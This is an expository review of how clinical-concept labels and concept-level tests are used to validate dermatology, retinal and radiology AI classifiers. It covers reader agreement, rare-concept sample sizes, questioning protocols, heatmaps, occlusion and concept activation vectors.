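*Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combines SkinCon, DermaCon-IN and two other collections into SkinLex, a set of 20,411 images. Those two had captions instead of concept labels, so a language model extracted the concepts from the captions. Wermelinger and colleagues warn that this can mark a feature as absent just because the caption doesn't mention it.

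### How often specialists agree

A biopsy can show whether a lesion is cancer, but not whether a dermatologist should call its pigment network atypical, so researchers judge concept labels largely by whether specialists agree on them. The simplest measure is the percentage of images on which two readers agree, but this can be high by chance. If a concept is rare, two readers who almost always answer "absent" would agree on most images even if they didn't look at them.

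Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both readers gave their answers at random, each at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are two invented concepts, each labelled by two readers on 100 images:

| | Both see it | Only one sees it | Neither sees it | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
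|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept in half the images | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Concept in a tenth of the images | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

For the common concept, each reader says "present" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. For the rare concept, each reader says "present" 10% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44.

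The lower value reflects real disagreement between the readers and isn't just an artefact of the formula. Each reader marked the rare concept in ten images, but both marked it in only five of the same images. If a classifier gave the second reader's answers and researchers scored it against the first reader, its sensitivity would be 50%. They might conclude that it can't detect the concept, although it does as well as a specialist. Researchers should therefore report the agreement between readers next to the classifier's result in any concept-level test.

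Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis*, measured how much agreement can differ between a diagnosis and the concepts behind it. Four dermatologists independently examined dermoscopic images of 204 skin lesions for basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. Their kappa for the diagnosis was 0.91, using Fleiss' version of the measure, which allows more than two readers. (The abstract gives 0.990.) Of the 91 lesions with a biopsy, all of which the four had called basal cell carcinoma, 88 were. Agreement on the individual criteria was much lower:

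| Criterion | Images in which the first dermatologist saw it | Kappa, all four dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Branching blood vessels | 102 | 0.67 |
| Ulceration | 72 | 0.56 |
| Blue-grey ovoid nests | 63 | 0.56 |
| Multiple blue-grey globules | 33 | 0.37 |
| Maple-leaf pattern | 28 | 0.28 |
| Pigment network (counts against the diagnosis) | 16 | 0.14 |
| Spoke-wheel pattern | 12 | 0.26 |

Rarer criteria generally had lower kappas, as expected from how kappa is calculated. Silva-Clavería and colleagues add that dermatologists who have already found clear signs of the cancer may overlook subtle ones that they no longer need for the diagnosis. Neither explanation fits the pigment network well. Three of the dermatologists agreed on it reasonably well, with pairwise kappas of 0.59 to 0.75, but the fourth had kappas of only 0.07 to 0.11 with the others. The fourth was probably using a different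 definition, so labelling more images would not improve the agreement.

These results are not unusually bad. Silva-Clavería and colleagues cite another study in which five dermatologists labelled 22 features, with kappas from 0.04 to 0.46.

The choice of labels also changes what a network learns. Silva-Clavería and colleagues trained the same network twice, once on the first dermatologist's labels and once on a consensus of all four. The two versions found the same set of criteria in only 55.5% of the test images. They formed the consensus with a method that alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each reader's error rates, which gives less weight to unreliable readers. A majority vote gave similar labels, differing by at most one criterion in 200 of the 204 images. The consensus therefore changes little between the two methods, but both use the same four readers' labels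 and would repeat an error that most of them shared.

Labels may not carry over between centres either. Rahman and colleagues trained a concept detector on Derm7pt and tested it on PH2, a set of 200 dermoscopic images labelled by experts elsewhere. Its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.92 for streaks, regression and blue-whitish veil, but only 0.58 for telling an atypical pigment network from a typical one. The two groups of experts may have defined typical and atypical differently. The detector also used images shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, which could blur the fine lines needed to tell the two apart.

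A single radiologist labelled the concepts in BUS-BRA, so the dataset can't provide a kappa for agreement between readers. Having a second reader label even a few hundred images would show which of the 15 concepts are reliable enough to test.

### How many images a rare concept needs

If a concept appears in 2% of images, researchers need to label about 5,000 images to find 100 examples. Recommended minimums for the smaller group in a test set start at 100. If two specialists each spend one minute on every image, the labelling takes about 167 hours of their combined time.

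Existing collections are often far too small. Of the 148 IDRiD images that Fountoukidou and Sznitman used, only three were grade 1 for macular edema. Even if a classifier graded all three correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 44% to 100%. A second collection added ten more grade 1 images.

Researchers need even more images to separate two concepts that usually occur together. Suppose a concept appears in 2% of images, and nine in ten of those also show another sign of the disease. Only 0.2% of all images then show the concept without that sign, so finding 100 of them would take 50,000 images.

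Researchers can save labour by using a detector to pick out likely examples of a concept, but this favours examples that are easy to detect. They can also fill gaps in one collection by pooling it with others, as Wermelinger and colleagues did with the four collections in SkinLex. For instance, DermaCon-IN has no images labelled "blue", but one of the caption-based collections supplied 97% of the "blue" examples in SkinLex. However, pooling can create a new shortcut. Another of the four collections, which shows patients from sub-Saharan Africa, supplied 92% of the images with excoriation (scratch marks), so a network could learn to recognise that collection instead of excoriation.

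### What a fixed list can leave out

Even a well-labelled list of concepts may omit some of what an image reveals about a disease. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of Derm7pt by Nápoles and colleagues (2026), in which 30.3% of the images had the same values for all seven criteria as an image with a different diagnosis. A diagnosis based on the criteria can be wrong less often than that. If nine benign moles and one melanoma share the same seven values, all ten count towards the figure, but calling them all benign would be wrong only once. Still, no rule that uses only those values could find the melanoma without also flagging the nine benign moles.

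Wermelinger and colleagues tested a longer list of 48 concepts by training a model to assign each SkinLex case to one of nine broad disease categories from the concept labels alone. Its average AUC across the categories was 0.86. To see how well the labels could separate the categories at best, they also fitted a model to the same cases used for scoring, and it reached 0.94. A model that used image features from a general-purpose network reached 0.89.

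The comparison doesn't show what caused the gap between 0.86 and 0.89. The images may contain signs of disease that are missing from the list, the captions may have omitted listed concepts that were visible, or the image features may have revealed which collection a case came from.

A long list can also include concepts that the diagnosis doesn't need. Wermelinger and colleagues removed concepts one at a time and could drop 18 of the 48 before the AUC fell significantly, but only eight before average precision did. They caution that a removed concept may still be useful, because the remaining ones may compensate for it. It may also matter for finer diagnoses, since 74% of the cases belonged to a single category, inflammatory disease. Variety mattered too, as the AUC was 0.69 with colours alone and 0.71 with shapes alone, compared with 0.83 for the full list in the same test.

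One objection to concept-level validation as a whole is that the lists of concepts may omit real signs of disease. Clinicians compile the lists from what they already know, but a network trained on many thousands of images might find a sign that nobody has described. A test limited to known concepts would then penalise the classifier for using a valid sign.

Failing such a test doesn't prove a classifier wrong, as the objection says. But a high AUC doesn't show that an unlisted signal is a sign of disease, because chest drains and violet ink can raise the AUC too. An unnamed pattern lacks the decades of medical evidence that support hard exudates, so the classifier's developers have to supply that evidence. They could start with images that have identical concept labels but different diagnoses, like those in Derm7pt. If the classifier still ranks the melanomas above the benign moles, it is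 using something that the labels don't capture. The developers would then have to show that the signal persists when they match patients for hospital, scanner and treatment, that it comes from the lesion and not its surroundings, and that it predicts the disease at other hospitals. If it meets all these conditions, clinicians can name it and add it to the list.

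## Asking a classifier about clinical concepts

With a list of clinical concepts and labels for them, researchers can ask a classifier questions such as "Are there hard exudates in this photograph?" or "Is the fovea in the upper left quarter?" The most direct test is to ask every question about every image and count the errors for each concept. Some teams instead choose which questions to ask, because a program can guess some answers without using the image, and because some questions matter far more to the diagnosis than others.

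### The visual Turing test of 2015

The idea comes from research on everyday photographs, where the usual tests measured how accurately a system detected and located objects. *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman, Geman and colleagues, 2015) proposed questioning the system instead, as Alan Turing had suggested for judging machine intelligence. A program called the query engine generates a yes/no question about a photograph, and a human operator either supplies the correct answer or rejects the question as ambiguous. The system answers, then receives the correct answer before the next question, so that an early mistake doesn't affect the rest of the test.

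The first version used photographs of city streets. In an example from Brown University (2015), the engine might generate questions about whether there is a person in one part of the photograph, then whether there is a second person, and then whether the two are talking. The operator would reject a question about whether someone is carrying something if another object hides most of that person's body.

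The engine uses a question only if "yes" and "no" are about equally likely, given the earlier questions and their correct answers. It estimates these probabilities from labelled training images. Suppose 400 of the images fit the answers so far. If 210 of them have a second person in the region, "yes" has a probability of 53%, so the engine can use a question about a second person. If 380 do, it can't, because always answering "yes" would be right 95% of the time. A system that relies only on what street scenes usually contain therefore gets about half the questions right, and it can do better only by using the image.

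### One curve for each concept

Fountoukidou and Sznitman adapted the test to medicine in 2019. The 2015 version relies on hand-made story lines that lead from one question to the next. Fountoukidou and Sznitman considered these hard to write for medical images, so they used a list of concepts instead. Every question has the form "Is concept c present in sample s?", where the sample is an image or part of one.

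The test combines the classifier's score f for "yes" with the correct answer, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

a = (f + correct answer)/2.

With an operating threshold of 0.5, each of the four possible outcomes occupies its own quarter of the line from 0 to 1:

| Correct answer | Score f | a | Outcome | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.1 | 0.05 | true negative | 0 to 0.25 |
| no | 0.8 | 0.40 | false positive | 0.25 to 0.5 |
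| yes | 0.3 | 0.65 | false negative | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| yes | 0.9 | 0.95 | true positive | 0.75 to 1 |

For each concept, the test counts how many answers fall into each bin of width 0.01 and fits a smooth curve to the counts with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives a band of uncertainty around the curve. The band is narrow near observed points and wide where there are none. With Fountoukidou and Sznitman's settings, the curve's heights at two values of a have a correlation of 0.61 if the values are 0.1 apart and 0.01 if they are 0.3 apart.

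The curve shows faults in the dataset as well as in the classifier. If the right half is nearly empty, few images contain the concept. A peak between 0.5 and 0.75 means the classifier often misses the concept.

To choose the next question, the program calculates the area of the 95% band for each concept, separately over the left half (images without the concept) and the right half (images with it). It picks the concept and half with the largest area, then an image to match. If the area is largest for images with streaks, the next question is about streaks in an image that has them. The program updates the curve after each answer and stops after a set number of questions or when the uncertainty is low enough.

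The width of the Gaussian process's uncertainty band depends on where along the line the answers fall, not on the counts themselves, so the band is not the same as a confidence interval for sensitivity. The answers of a nearly perfect classifier all lie close to 0 or 1, so the band stays wide in the middle however many questions the classifier gets right. The layout of the line also causes the smoothing to blend the two worst kinds of error, because a false positive with a score of 1 and a false negative with a score of 0 both give a = 0.5.

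### Rare concepts in the 2019 experiments

Fountoukidou and Sznitman tried the method on three kinds of image. The third was the optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows the retina in cross-section.

| Images | Test images | Concepts | Possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs from IDRiD | 43 | 4 kinds of lesion, including hard exudates | 172 |
| Dermoscopic images from a 2018 skin lesion competition | 100 | 5 structures, including pigment network and streaks | 500 |
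| OCT scans of patients with macular disease | 200 | 11 signs of disease | 2,200 |

They trained a neural network for each kind of image to score every concept. They also simulated three classifiers with known behaviour. The first answered 90% of questions correctly for the most common concept and 50% for the others, the second did the reverse, and the third answered 70% correctly for every concept.

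They then compared four ways of choosing questions: at random, by how unpredictable the answer is (as in 2015), by uncertainty, and by uncertainty and unpredictability together. After 100 questions about the OCT scans, the random and unpredictability strategies had produced few questions about geographic atrophy, a rare sign in which patches of retinal cells die. Both strategies that used uncertainty had produced enough for a more confident assessment. When the researchers ran each strategy through all the questions ten times, average uncertainty also reached its lowest point sooner with the two uncertainty strategies.

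Random questioning tends to miss rare concepts. Suppose ten of the 200 scans show geographic atrophy. Only ten of the 2,200 possible questions are about geographic atrophy in a scan that shows it, and 100 random questions have a 63% chance of including none of those ten. A tester could solve this without a Gaussian process by drawing a fixed number of images with and without each concept, but the experiments did not include a comparison with this method.

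The test also saves only the classifier's computing time. Experts still have to label everything in advance, because the program needs those labels to choose an image that contains streaks. A computer could put all 2,200 questions to a network within minutes, so the saving here is small. Fountoukidou and Sznitman had larger tests in mind, because a single image can yield millions of regions to ask about.

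The simulated classifiers don't show that the test finds faults that ordinary metrics miss. With five equally weighted concepts, as in the skin images, their overall accuracies would be 58%, 82% and 70%, so accuracy alone would tell them apart. The experiments mostly measured how fast uncertainty fell, and they didn't uncover a fault in a trained classifier whose AUC had looked good. The test sets were also small. If 20 of the 43 retinal photographs contained a certain lesion and the network found it in 18, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 70% to 97%.

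The method also treats concepts as independent, but retinal lesions are not. For example, a set of 100 photographs might include 40 that show both hard exudates and haemorrhages, five that show only exudates, five that show only haemorrhages and 50 that show neither. A classifier that detects haemorrhages perfectly and gives the same answer for exudates would have a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 91% for exudates. The curve for exudates would look good, although the classifier can't recognise them at all. Its answers about exudates would be wrong for all ten photographs that show only one of the two lesions, but the test doesn't specifically select those photographs.

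### Training a program to ask what matters

In 2023, Fountoukidou and Sznitman raised a different objection to their own method, which is that it chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about a whole dataset, regardless of how much they matter for the diagnosis. In their new version, a program questions the classifier about one image at a time until the answers are enough for a diagnosis. The task was to grade diabetic macular edema, which depends on whether there are hard exudates and how close they are to the fovea.

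The program chooses from 15 possible questions, which cover three concepts (hard exudates, the fovea and the optic disc) in five regions (the whole image and each quarter). It is trained by reinforcement learning, so it tries out actions and learns which ones lead to reward. It receives a reward of 1 when the answers are enough to determine a grade, 0 for each question before that, and −1 for a repeated question. Each extra question multiplies the final reward by 0.8, so reaching a grade after one question gives a reward of 1, after four questions 0.51, and after eight 0.21. At each step, a small neural network uses the answers so far to estimate the future reward for each question, and the program asks the one with the highest estimate.

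Fountoukidou and Sznitman trained this network in two ways. In Monte Carlo learning, they updated it after each complete series of questions, using the rewards earned in that series. In Q-learning, they updated it after every question, using the immediate reward plus the network's estimate of the value of the best next question.

They also used two sets of stopping criteria. Under the simpler criteria, answering "no" to whether the whole image contains exudates is enough to assign grade 0. If there are exudates, the agent has to determine whether they are in the same quarter as the fovea, and where the optic disc is. The stricter criteria require it to locate the fovea and the disc in healthy eyes too, because a system that understands retinal photographs should be able to find both.

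The comparison strategies were random questions, a "textbook" strategy that follows the grading rule, and two strategies taken from decision trees. The trees had learned to predict the grade from series of questions and answers, with the questions chosen at random for one tree and by the textbook strategy for the other. Both trees predicted the grade with more than 90% accuracy on test images under the simpler criteria, but the questioning strategies taken from them performed poorly. The textbook strategy never includes a question about the optic disc for a healthy eye, so the tree trained on its questions learned that it could treat the absence of such a question as a sign of health, which is the kind of shortcut the dataset was meant to expose in classifiers.

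The trained agents needed slightly fewer questions than the textbook strategy. When every answer was correct, Q-learning reached a grade after 4.3 questions on average under the simpler criteria, compared with 4.7 for the textbook strategy and 8.9 for random questioning. Fountoukidou and Sznitman suggest that the agents exploited regularities in the data, such as the quarter where the optic disc usually is. For grade 1, however, Q-learning needed 10 questions, while the textbook strategy needed 8.1. The agents had few grade 1 images to learn from.

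### Three responders with 70% accuracy

A good questioner should also distinguish a competent classifier from an incompetent one when both have the same accuracy. Fountoukidou and Sznitman simulated three responders, each right on 70% of all possible questions. The "reasonable" one was right on 95% of the questions relevant to the diagnosis and less often on the rest. The "unreasonable" one was right on 95% of the irrelevant questions, and the "random" one made mistakes regardless of relevance.

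The two responders are extreme cases. If five of the 15 questions are relevant to an image, the reasonable responder answers 95% of those five correctly, and the unreasonable one only 20%.

For each strategy, the researchers worked out how accurate each responder appeared to be on the questions it received. They expressed this as a probability distribution over possible accuracies. A responder that gets 40 of 50 questions right has a distribution that peaks at 80% and becomes narrower with more questions, so they used the same number of answers for every strategy. They then measured how far apart the three distributions were by their information radius,

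R = ⅓ Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄),

where p̄ is the average of the three distributions and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. R is 0 if the three distributions are identical. If they don't overlap at all, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. (The reported values only make sense with logarithms to base 2.)

| Strategy | R, simpler criteria | R, stricter criteria |
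|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.259 | 0.413 |
| Decision tree, random training questions | 0.709 | 0.591 |
| Decision tree, textbook training questions | 0.815 | 1.039 |
| Textbook | 1.104 | 0.855 |
| Agent, Monte Carlo learning | 1.060 | 1.370 |
| Agent, Q-learning | 1.235 | 0.896 |

Textbook questions separate the responders, but random questions barely do. The Q-learning agent separates them best under the simpler criteria. Under the stricter criteria, it does only slightly better than the textbook and worse than the Monte Carlo agent and one of the decision trees. That tree needed 9.7 questions to reach a grade under these criteria, while the textbook needed 6.6, so a strategy can separate responders well without asking questions the way a clinician would.

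The information radius measures how far apart the three responders' distributions are, but not which responder did better. Asking only irrelevant questions would also separate the responders, but the unreasonable one would look best. Readers therefore need to see the distributions as well as the radius.

The textbook strategy was also almost certain to succeed, because the researchers defined the reasonable responder as one that does well on relevant questions, and the strategy is to ask relevant questions. The experiment shows that an average over all questions can hide an important difference, but it does not show that a trained agent is needed to find it. A tester could ask all 15 questions about every image and report accuracy on the relevant ones separately. The experiment included no trained classifiers, so it is unknown whether real ones differ in this way.

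Following the classifier's own answers can also make wrong answers look efficient, a problem the 2015 test avoided by supplying the correct answers. If a responder wrongly reports no exudates, the textbook strategy records grade 0 under the simpler criteria and stops testing. It earned an average reward of 0.61 when it questioned the random responder and 0.58 when every answer was correct.

### Answers that contradict each other

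A tester can also use questions to find contradictions in a classifier's answers. Fountoukidou and Sznitman give the example of a classifier that reports a structure in the whole image but in none of its quarters. A tester could find this contradiction without expert labels.

In *Consistency-preserving Visual Question Answering in Medical Imaging*, Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2022) studied contradictions between a diagnosis and the findings behind it. Their network takes a retinal photograph and a written question. The main question is about the grade of macular edema, and the sub-questions are about hard exudates in the whole image, the macula or another region. For a question about a region, they black out the rest of the photograph.

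They measured consistency in two ways. C1 is the share of sub-questions that the network answers correctly when it has the grade right, and C2 is the share of grades it gets right when all its answers to the sub-questions are correct. To raise consistency, they added a penalty during training:

penalty = H(sub) × max(0, γ − H(main)).

H is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, so it is small for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The setting γ determines when the penalty applies. With γ = 1, a network that gives the correct grade a probability of 0.9 and the correct sub-answer only 0.2 gets a penalty of 1.44. If the probability of the correct sub-answer rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. If the network gives the correct grade a probability of only 0.3, there is no penalty, because the grade is wrong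 anyway.

| Average of ten training runs | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, grade | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 81.5% | 80.2% | 89.2% | 96.9% |
| An earlier method for consistency | 80.6% | 77.5% | 88.2% | 94.6% |
| With the penalty | 83.5% | 80.7% | 94.2% | 98.1% |

Without the penalty, the network was wrong on about 11% of the sub-questions for photographs it had graded correctly. A test of grades alone would have counted all these photographs as successes. The penalty nearly halved these errors but raised grading accuracy by only half a percentage point.

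Both measures compare the answers with the truth and only indirectly with each other. If an eye is grade 2 and the network reports grade 0 and no exudates, its answers are consistent, but C1 leaves them out because the grade is wrong. A high C1 also doesn't prove that the network derives the grade from the exudates. For questions about the whole image, the network might instead infer that there are no exudates because the photograph looks healthy. The blacked-out photographs make this inference harder for questions about regions.

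Consistency between different wordings of the same question is even weaker evidence. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested five versions of two medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They asked each model paraphrased questions about chest X-rays, then repeated the questions without the X-ray. One model, LLaVA-Rad, changed its answer under at least one paraphrase for only 1.5% of questions from a Spanish collection. But 98.5% of its answers were both stable across paraphrases and the same without an image. It was still 82.6% accurate, because the correct answer was "yes" for 81% of the questions.

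An unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored the image. Suppose a model reads every X-ray correctly and answers "yes" whenever it has no X-ray. Removing the image would leave its answer unchanged on the 81% of questions where "yes" is correct. Sadanandan and Behzadan accept that their figures are an upper bound, and found that LLaVA-Rad's probabilities did shift when the image was missing.

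They also report that the more consistent models had a larger share of answers that were stable and also stayed the same without the image. This share had a correlation of −0.89 with the rate of changed answers. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, since answers that are both stable and unaffected by removing the image can't outnumber the stable ones. But the counts for one model, MedGemma, suggest there is also a real effect. On 98 questions with balanced answers, 45% of the original model's stable answers stayed the same without the image, compared with 82% after the most extensive training for consistency. Training a model to give stable answers may therefore teach it to rely on the wording.

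### Questions for current vision-language models

The 2019 test needed a network with a separate output for every concept, whereas anyone can ask a vision-language model about a concept in ordinary words. This makes testing much easier, but it brings back the problem of answers that a model can guess. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above chance without the images on 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, even though clinicians agreed that the questions could not be answered without them. The models may, for example, have memorised the questions or known which diagnoses are common. Few medical tests apply the 2015 rule that "yes" and "no" must be equally likely given everything already known.

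*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* tests models on seven findings, using 432 X-rays with each finding and 432 without it, in equal numbers for each sex and age group. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed every pneumothorax, whereas Lingshu found 67% and MedGemma 38%. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical adaptations of Qwen2.5-VL, so the underlying network does not explain the difference between them. The two models that missed every case often described the signs of a collapsed lung fluently before reporting that they were absent.

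The researchers looked for an explanation for the failure by trying different prompts, full-resolution images and a version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger. These changes made little difference, and the larger model found only 4% of cases. The two models also missed all 432 cases, including the 144 largest, in a second collection where radiologists had outlined every pneumothorax.

The wording of a question can change a model's result without changing its ability. When HuatuoGPT-Vision had to answer in one word, it found 79% of lung nodules, up from almost none, but its false alarm rate rose by about as much. A tester who counted only the nodules found would have concluded that the model had become better at detecting them, when it was just answering "yes" more often.

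A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the network has failed to detect the finding. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict pneumothorax from the numbers inside each model at the point where it produces its answer. On the collection with outlines, this gave an AUC of 0.85 for Lingshu, 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL, although the last two answered "no" every time. Those two models therefore contained some information about pneumothorax that didn't change their answers. A yes/no test measures the whole path from image to answer, which is what matters to a user, but it can't show where on that path an error arises.

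Other tests break a diagnosis down into simpler questions. *RadSight* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) began with models that left abnormalities out of their radiology reports. The researchers asked the models directly whether a disease was present, and then about basic properties of the abnormality, such as its location, size and shape. The models kept failing, so the researchers concluded that the main problem was perception. They built a benchmark of 1.13 million items on X-rays and CT scans to measure it.

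Eight existing models, each with at most eight billion parameters, scored between 27 and 41 out of 100 on questions about properties. Their AUCs for detecting abnormalities were between 0.54 and 0.70. Liu and colleagues then trained their own model, RadSight, first on such questions and then on diagnosis. Its two versions scored 52 and 54 on the property questions, with AUCs of about 0.81 and 0.80.

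Failing at both simple and complex questions doesn't show that one failure causes the other. Adding the perception questions to RadSight's training gives better evidence, because it raised a score for the findings in the model's CT reports from 15.9 to 26.2. But this step also added over four million training examples, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. RadSight also has an advantage on the benchmark, because the same team produced the training and test questions from the same kinds of annotation. Its lead over the best existing model was smaller, at 44.8 to 39.6, on a separate test of tumour questions for which it had no specific training.

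*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) also points to perception as a weakness. It reports that models are often less accurate on medical images when asked to reason step by step than when asked for the answer directly, and proposes that the reasoning builds on what the model has misperceived. Multiple-choice questions can hide such weaknesses. In a test with 1,245 questions from orthopaedics and sports medicine, *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) found accuracies above 90% on multiple-choice questions but barely 60% on open questions that required combining images with text.

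Breaking results down by concept also requires large tests. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, asked ten models 1,000 questions about five kinds of medical image. Performance varied considerably with the kind of image and question, but the differences among the best models were not statistically significant. The questions fell into four categories, so an even split would leave only 50 for each combination of image and question type, too few for a precise estimate.

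### Recognising a finding and using it

Even a large test with perfect labels would not show whether a classifier uses the concepts it recognises. The networks in the 2019 experiments gave scores for lesions and other signs, but no diagnosis that those concepts could influence. In the 2023 version, the grade comes from applying the textbook rule to the answers. A classifier that grades the eye directly may reach its grade differently.

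Fountoukidou and Sznitman suggest also asking such a classifier for the grade and checking whether it matches the grade implied by its other answers. A mismatch would reveal a fault, but the two grades could agree only because of a correlation in the data. If the clinic that treats the severe cases has its own camera, for example, a network could recognise exudates correctly but base the grade on which camera took the photograph. To check whether the grade depends on the exudates, a tester has to remove them from a photograph, or from the network's internal representation of it, and see whether the grade changes.

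## Testing whether a diagnosis depends on a concept

Many teams first check what a diagnosis depends on with a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influence the classifier's score. A heatmap can show that a network responds to the lower left of a retinal photograph, but not whether it is responding to hard exudates, a haemorrhage or a camera reflection. Two other methods test named concepts. Concept activation vectors measure whether the score rises as the network's internal values move towards a concept. Counterfactual images are edited versions of an image that show which visible changes accompany changes in the score.

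### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

The simplest heatmap shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, combines the coarse feature maps from one of the network's last layers. *Evaluating Explainability* defines a heatmap as plausible if it highlights the areas where a human expert would expect to see the disease.

A plausible heatmap may still provide little information about the classifier. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and drew the heatmap again. With some heatmap methods, the map barely changed, so it could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

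Recent results vary with the method. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) reports that DenseNet-121 marginally failed this check, with a correlation of 0.51 between the maps before and after randomisation. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports that the same type of network passed when the maps were made with Grad-CAM, where the correlation was 0.03.

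Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether users can tell from a heatmap that a prediction is wrong. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on X-rays from the NIH and tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On Stanford images that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the finding in 58% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38% for the transformer. The radiologists' marks fell inside it in 89%.

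For each positive call, the researchers then measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. If the chest region covers 60% of an image and contains 90% of the heatmap's total, this measure is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. For DenseNet-121, it separated correct positive calls from false ones with an AUC of 0.48 at the NIH, no better than chance, and 0.62 in Hanoi. The distance between the classifier's score and the operating threshold did better at both, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.69. Adding the heatmap measure to a warning system based on the classifier's confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011, and made the system worse in Hanoi. This was because the researchers had tuned the system at the NIH, where calls with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, while in Hanoi they were more often right.

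This measure is crude, since a heatmap centred on the wrong lung would still score well. But Zain and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around individual findings. When the classifier gave the wrong label, the heatmap often still highlighted a real abnormality, so a correctly placed heatmap doesn't show that the label is correct.

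### Covering up part of the image

A more direct test is to cover part of an image and measure how much the score changes. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) describes an experiment that covered each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn and compared the score changes with the heatmap. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.14. The paper's own method, PACE, adds information about image anomalies that the classifier never received. Its maps overlapped more with radiologists' boxes when the criterion for a match was loose, but agreed less with the score changes. Making a heatmap look more like radiologists' boxes can therefore make it a less accurate description of the classifier.

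Covering any large area may lower the score, so the test needs a comparison. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) proposes one for mammograms. The tester fills in the lesion using the surrounding tissue, then does the same to as many as five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If the score falls by 2.0 for the lesion and by 0.3 on average for the other regions, the classifier's reliance on the lesion is the difference, 1.7. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value instead can distort the result, because the network has never seen such images.

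Researchers can apply the same idea to a system's answers about concepts. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) divided each of 40 retinal photographs into about seven regions and made 50 copies with different regions blacked out. They recorded how the scores for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc changed. They then fitted a simpler model to predict these changes from which regions were covered, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

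Researchers tested two systems, a program that outlines structures and a vision-language model. If a system bases its answer about vessels on the vessels, covering more of them should change the answer more. For the vision-language model, the correlation between the amount covered and the change in the answer was 0.58 to 0.71 across four image collections. For lesions it was only 0.18 to 0.45, and none of those results was statistically significant. In several collections, the outlining program's results were clearer for lesions than for vessels. Adding a hospital logo also changed which regions mattered for the outlining program's vessel score. The overlap between the regions before and after was only 0.25 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

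With ten photographs from each collection, these figures are rough. ConceptSMILE also tests only the concept scores, not whether a diagnosis depends on them.

### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector represents a concept as a direction inside the network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method, which they call TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test whether a retinopathy classifier is sensitive to hard exudates, a researcher would take these steps:

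1. Collect photographs that show exudates and a comparison set, usually of random images. Thirty examples of a concept were enough in one of Kim and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs.
2. Pass both sets through the classifier and record its activations, the numbers that one chosen layer computes for each image.
3. Fit a linear separator, which is a flat boundary between the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the images with exudates.
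4. Take a new set of photographs with the diagnosis of interest. For each photograph x, calculate how the diagnosis score would respond to a small step in the direction of v.
5. Count the share of photographs for which the response is positive.

If f(x) stands for the activations and h for the score that the rest of the network computes from them (before its conversion to a probability), the response in step 4 is the directional derivative

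S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

and the result of step 5 is

TCAV score = (number of photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of photographs).

Suppose a layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). For four photographs, the gradients ∇h are (1, 0.5), (2, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.5, −1). The dot product of each gradient with v gives S = 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.5. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

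The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S. A concept that slightly raises every diagnosis score gets a 1, while one that greatly raises half of them and slightly lowers the rest gets 0.5.

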